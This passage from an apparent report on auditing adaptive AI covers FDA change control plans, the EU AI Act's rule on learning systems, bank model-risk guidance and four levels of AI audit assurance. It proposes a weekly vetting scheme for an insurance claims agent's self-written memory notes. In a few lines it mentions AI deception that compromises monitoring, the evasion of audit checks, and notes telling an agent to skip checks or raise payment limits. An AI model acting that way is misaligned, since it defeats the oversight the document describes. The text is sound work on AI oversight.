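The claims agent may also change too fast for the auditor to gather enough evidence about each version. Suppose a bad note raises its error rate to 1%, and 50 claims later another note happens to correct the problem. Even if the auditor began a fresh bet at the first note, the agent would have only about a 9% chance of making the two errors needed for an alarm. An alarm shows that the agent exceeded its limit at some point, but the version responsible may already have been replaced. Without an alarm,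 the auditor still can't conclude that the current version is safe, since it may have decided only a few claims. To prevent errors by such short-lived versions, the insurer has to check each note before the agent uses it.

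## Can an auditor approve the way a system changes?

The insurer's rules for checking notes can stay the same while the claims agent changes, so an auditor could approve those rules instead of each version of the agent. Some regulators already approve a written plan for changing a product when they approve the product itself, and the approval then covers later versions made under the plan.

### Predetermined change control plans

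The most detailed scheme of this kind is for medical devices in the United States. The maker of a device that uses AI generally needs permission from the FDA to sell it, and needs permission again for a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. If the FDA has also authorised a predetermined change control plan, the maker can carry out the changes in the plan without applying again. The FDA explained what it expects in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and reissued the guidance in August 2025. Both editions recommend that a plan have three parts:

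- The description of modifications lists each planned change and what the device should be able to do afterwards.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes pass marks that the maker sets in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive-care program that monitors signals such as a patient's heart trace and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The retrained version's sensitivity, the share of unstable episodes it detects, must stay within a set margin of the original's. If it passes the agreed tests, the maker can release it, update the labelling and tell users.

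The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose that the original device detects 90% of episodes and the margin is three percentage points. The maker wants a test that a version with a sensitivity of only 87% would pass just 2.5% of the time, and that an equally good version would pass 80% of the time. Treating the original 90% as exact, the number of episodes needed is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.03^2} \approx 780.$$

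A large hospital group could collect that many. In the FDA's second scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins, and the maker wants to advertise this. The maker has to apply again because the plan included no method for testing predictions.

The FDA also wants makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent modified version. This guards against the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated.

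If a version fails its test and the maker can't resolve the failure, the protocol should require the maker to record the failure and not release the change. The record matters because makers can retrain as often as they like. If a maker tested 20 versions independently, each with a sensitivity of 87%, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed. The FDA allows another test when the maker traces a failure to something unrelated to the plan. An auditor should look closely at those retests, since a maker under pressure can usually find an unrelated cause to blame.

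### Who updates the devices

A plan must state whether people or software will make each change. The FDA is willing to consider automatic changes and suggests that makers set guardrails to limit them. In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), its staff confirmed that the guidance covers devices that learn continuously. They said it also covers generative AI but makes no specific recommendations for it.

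In practice, medical devices are updated by their makers. *AEGIS*, a paper on governing adaptive medical AI, reports that marketed devices are generally locked after authorisation, so they stop learning. The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with machine learning by June 2026.

Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, was updated under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the FDA authorised the plan together with the original device. The developers retrained the locked model and tested it on patients whose data they had not used in training. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears) as the original. Before release, the developers also had to show that it was no worse than the previous version for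 subgroups of patients. In the earlier calculations for the claims agent, "no worse" was an assumption that the auditor had to justify.

RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found most makers of AI devices were not using such plans and called this a missed opportunity. China is stricter about learning in use, and its regulator doesn't allow a medical device to adapt while doctors are using it, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*.

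The American plans have mostly led to a series of frozen versions, each tested before release. This is good evidence that an approval can remain valid after retraining, but we can learn little from it about a device that updates itself between patients.

### Learning systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has a similar exception for planned changes. Before selling a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, a provider must check it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider may do this assessment itself, so it isn't necessarily an audit. A substantially modified system legally counts as new and needs another assessment.

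Article 43(4) exempts some changes from a new conformity assessment if the system goes on learning after its release. The provider must have fixed the changes in advance, assessed them in the original conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, gives the same rule and makes clear that it covers systems that adapt automatically. A provider could therefore let a system learn from its users without a new assessment, as long as the changes stayed within the limits it had assessed.

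These duties don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety law.

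The EU AI Act also doesn't specify how precise providers' limits must be, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as possible. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), notes that providers have a strategic choice, because a broad first assessment leaves fewer changes that need a new assessment. CERRE's corporate members, including Apple and Microsoft, supported the series that includes the paper, though CERRE says the views are the author's own.

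A broad plan needs equally broad tests. If the insurer's plan said only that "the agent may improve through experience", almost any note would fit it, and the approval would mean very little. The FDA similarly says that more comprehensive testing may support a wider set of changes.

CERRE gives several examples of changes that are hard to classify. An employer might lower the cut-off score for its shortlist through a settings page, which changes who gets an interview without changing any code. A vendor might replace the language model inside a recruitment tool and greatly change the tool's accuracy. Whether that counts as a substantial modification depends partly on whether the first assessment anticipated it.

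In another example, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its model on newer patients, as its approved plan allows, and the estimates become more accurate for elderly people. Nobody has changed the alarm system, but it was tested with the old estimates, so it may now perform worse, and no one has assessed that risk. An insurer whose fraud filter depends on the agent's decisions would need a plan that covers both the filter and the agent.

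CERRE's most important criticism is that the provision on changes of purpose is poorly suited to general-purpose systems. The rules on modification compare a system with the version that was assessed for a stated purpose. A general-purpose assistant usually has no such assessment, because its provider didn't sell it for a high-risk use. If it can plan and use tools, it may begin to do high-risk work, such as comparing job candidates, without anyone deciding to use it for that. CERRE asks for clearer guidance on such systems.

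### What bank regulators kept and left out

Banks have long used models whose accuracy can decline, such as those that predict which borrowers will default. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on such models, SR 11-7, which dated from 2011. The new guidance is SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

SR 26-2 keeps the three parts of validation from SR 11-7:

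- Validators assess a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data make sense. When the theory is hard to evaluate, they can use interpretability measures or compare the model with others.
- In outcomes analysis, they compare the model's outputs with what actually happened. Backtests are one way to do this. If errors go beyond the bank's own limits, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model.
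- Ongoing monitoring shows whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

The regulators also kept the idea of "effective challenge", which means that the people who criticise a model should have the expertise to understand it, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. The same principles apply to a vendor's model, even if the vendor won't reveal its code.

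All this would suit the claims agent quite well, because the insurer can compare payments with later facts and monitor the results, even though it can't say much about the agent's conceptual soundness. However, SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators say only that a bank's existing risk management should guide its choice of controls for those systems. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the other two agencies, says in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use such AI.

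Even for the models it covers, SR 26-2 is weaker than a change plan. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They also don't approve limits for future changes, so each bank decides how much a model may change before someone has to validate it again.

### Four levels of assurance

A change plan is useful only if someone can tell whether the company follows it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. At a higher level, the auditor relies less on what the company says and can be more confident in the conclusion. Even at a high level, the auditor may conclude that the company's safeguards are poor.

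| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, some internal documents and interviews | Hidden systems, and differences between documents and actual practice |
| 2: Moderate | Months or longer | Partial access to internals, incident records, wider interviews and some monitoring | Problems in areas not sampled, and sophisticated fraud |
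| 3: High | Several years | Full access to models and training data, with extensive monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4: Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

The levels handle change very differently. A level 1 auditor might report that, in three weeks of tests, they found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues say that such conclusions soon go out of date. At level 2, the auditor also checks that the models being examined are the ones the company has deployed, which deals with the switching problem that Godinot and colleagues studied. At level 3, the auditor uses monitoring tools to look for shifts in behaviour and for training that the company hasn't disclosed, and so can tell when a finding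 is no longer valid.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for all such companies and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. By January 2026, when they wrote, auditors had already tried level 1, but the two highest levels were not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues thought those levels might become possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon. They estimated, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that audits at the two highest levels would cost several million dollars a year.

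They would continuously audit only the parts of a system that change fastest, using automated tools. A company's governance changes slowly, so a thorough review from time to time is enough, with an extra review after a new release or serious incident. The claims agent needs the same mix of reviews and monitoring, and its notes are among the parts that automated tools should watch. But those notes belong to the insurer, so an audit of the company that built the agent's model wouldn't cover them, and someone else would have to audit them.

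### Where advance approval works

The patient monitor suits advance approval because its maker knows what it wants to change and how to measure the result. The maker aims to improve one figure without worsening another, and doctors can establish whether a patient really became unstable. The maker also decides when to release the update, so it can finish testing first.

Approval becomes much harder when any of these conditions is missing. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* discusses a proposal to add change plans to the EU's rules for medical devices. It warns that the plans cover only changes a maker can anticipate when it applies, and that anticipating changes is often impossible for innovative AI. A maker that plans to retrain a model on more scans, for example, may not foresee what else the model will learn from them.

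The number of changes also matters. The FDA asks for a limited number of specific modifications and an impact assessment that considers how they affect one another. Even ten optional changes allow 1,024 combinations. The claims agent's 3,000 notes form about 4.5 million pairs, any of which might lead to a bad decision when the search retrieves both notes for the same claim. Nobody can assess those pairs one by one, so the insurer would have to test the memory as a whole.

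Tests can also miss effects that the plan doesn't mention. A test that measured only usefulness would have passed most of the agents with unsafe skills in Mao and colleagues' study.

### A plan for an agent that writes its own notes

An auditor could approve changes to the claims agent in advance, even though nobody knows what it will write, because a plan for those changes doesn't have to predict each note. The plan can specify what kinds of note the agent may use and what the agent must still be able to do after adding them. It can also require someone to test the notes before the agent uses them.

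Under such a plan, the agent would write its notes into a holding area that it can't read. The description of modifications would allow notes about how to read documents or apply policy terms. It would forbid notes that name a trusted builder, raise a payment limit or tell the agent to skip a check. Once a week, the insurer would remove any forbidden notes and prepare a trial memory containing the rest.

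The protocol would then require the insurer to test the agent on claims it has never learned from, using its old memory, its trial memory and its original empty memory. People would examine the decisions that differ. The tests would also include forged invoices, honest claims that look suspicious, and requests the agent should refuse. If the trial memory failed, the insurer would keep the old one and record the failure. If the trial memory passed but caused trouble later, the insurer could restore the old one within minutes.

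This turns an agent that changes 100 times a day into one that changes 52 times a year. Each version makes about 700 decisions, so a week without errors is evidence that that version's error rate is below about 0.4%. But the agent learns everything up to a week late. If fraudsters find a new trick on Monday, the agent may keep falling for it until the next update unless people intervene. The delay seems acceptable for insurance claims, but it might not be for an agent that defends a computer network against attacks that change hourly.

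The auditor can also measure how well the procedure works. Suppose she submits 60 varied bad notes, mixed in with ordinary ones, and the procedure stops them all. By the rule of three, she can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of notes like those. If one in 1,000 of the agent's notes is harmful, the agent writes about 36 of them a year, and fewer than two should get through. This estimate depends on how closely her test notes resemble the agent's harmful ones, and it stops applying if the agent starts writing kinds of bad note that she didn't think of.

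The plan depends heavily on the agent having one job. A general-purpose assistant might answer customers, write software and book travel. No set of test cases covers everything people could ask of it, and a note that helps with one task may do harm in another. The plan can still limit which accounts such an assistant may open, how much it may spend and whom it may contact. Like the claims agent's payment limit, these restrictions hold regardless of what is in its memory, but they don't prevent harm from things it is allowed to do, such as giving a customer bad advice.

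The auditor can instead approve the assistant only for named tasks that have their own tests. Everything else it does would fall outside the approval, just as the patient monitor's ability to predict instability fell outside its maker's plan. The employer could still use the assistant for other work, but couldn't cite the audit as a reason to trust it there. This only works if someone notices when the assistant takes on a new kind of task, for example if one approved for summarising CVs gradually starts choosing whom to interview. The plan should therefore require a log of what each request was for.
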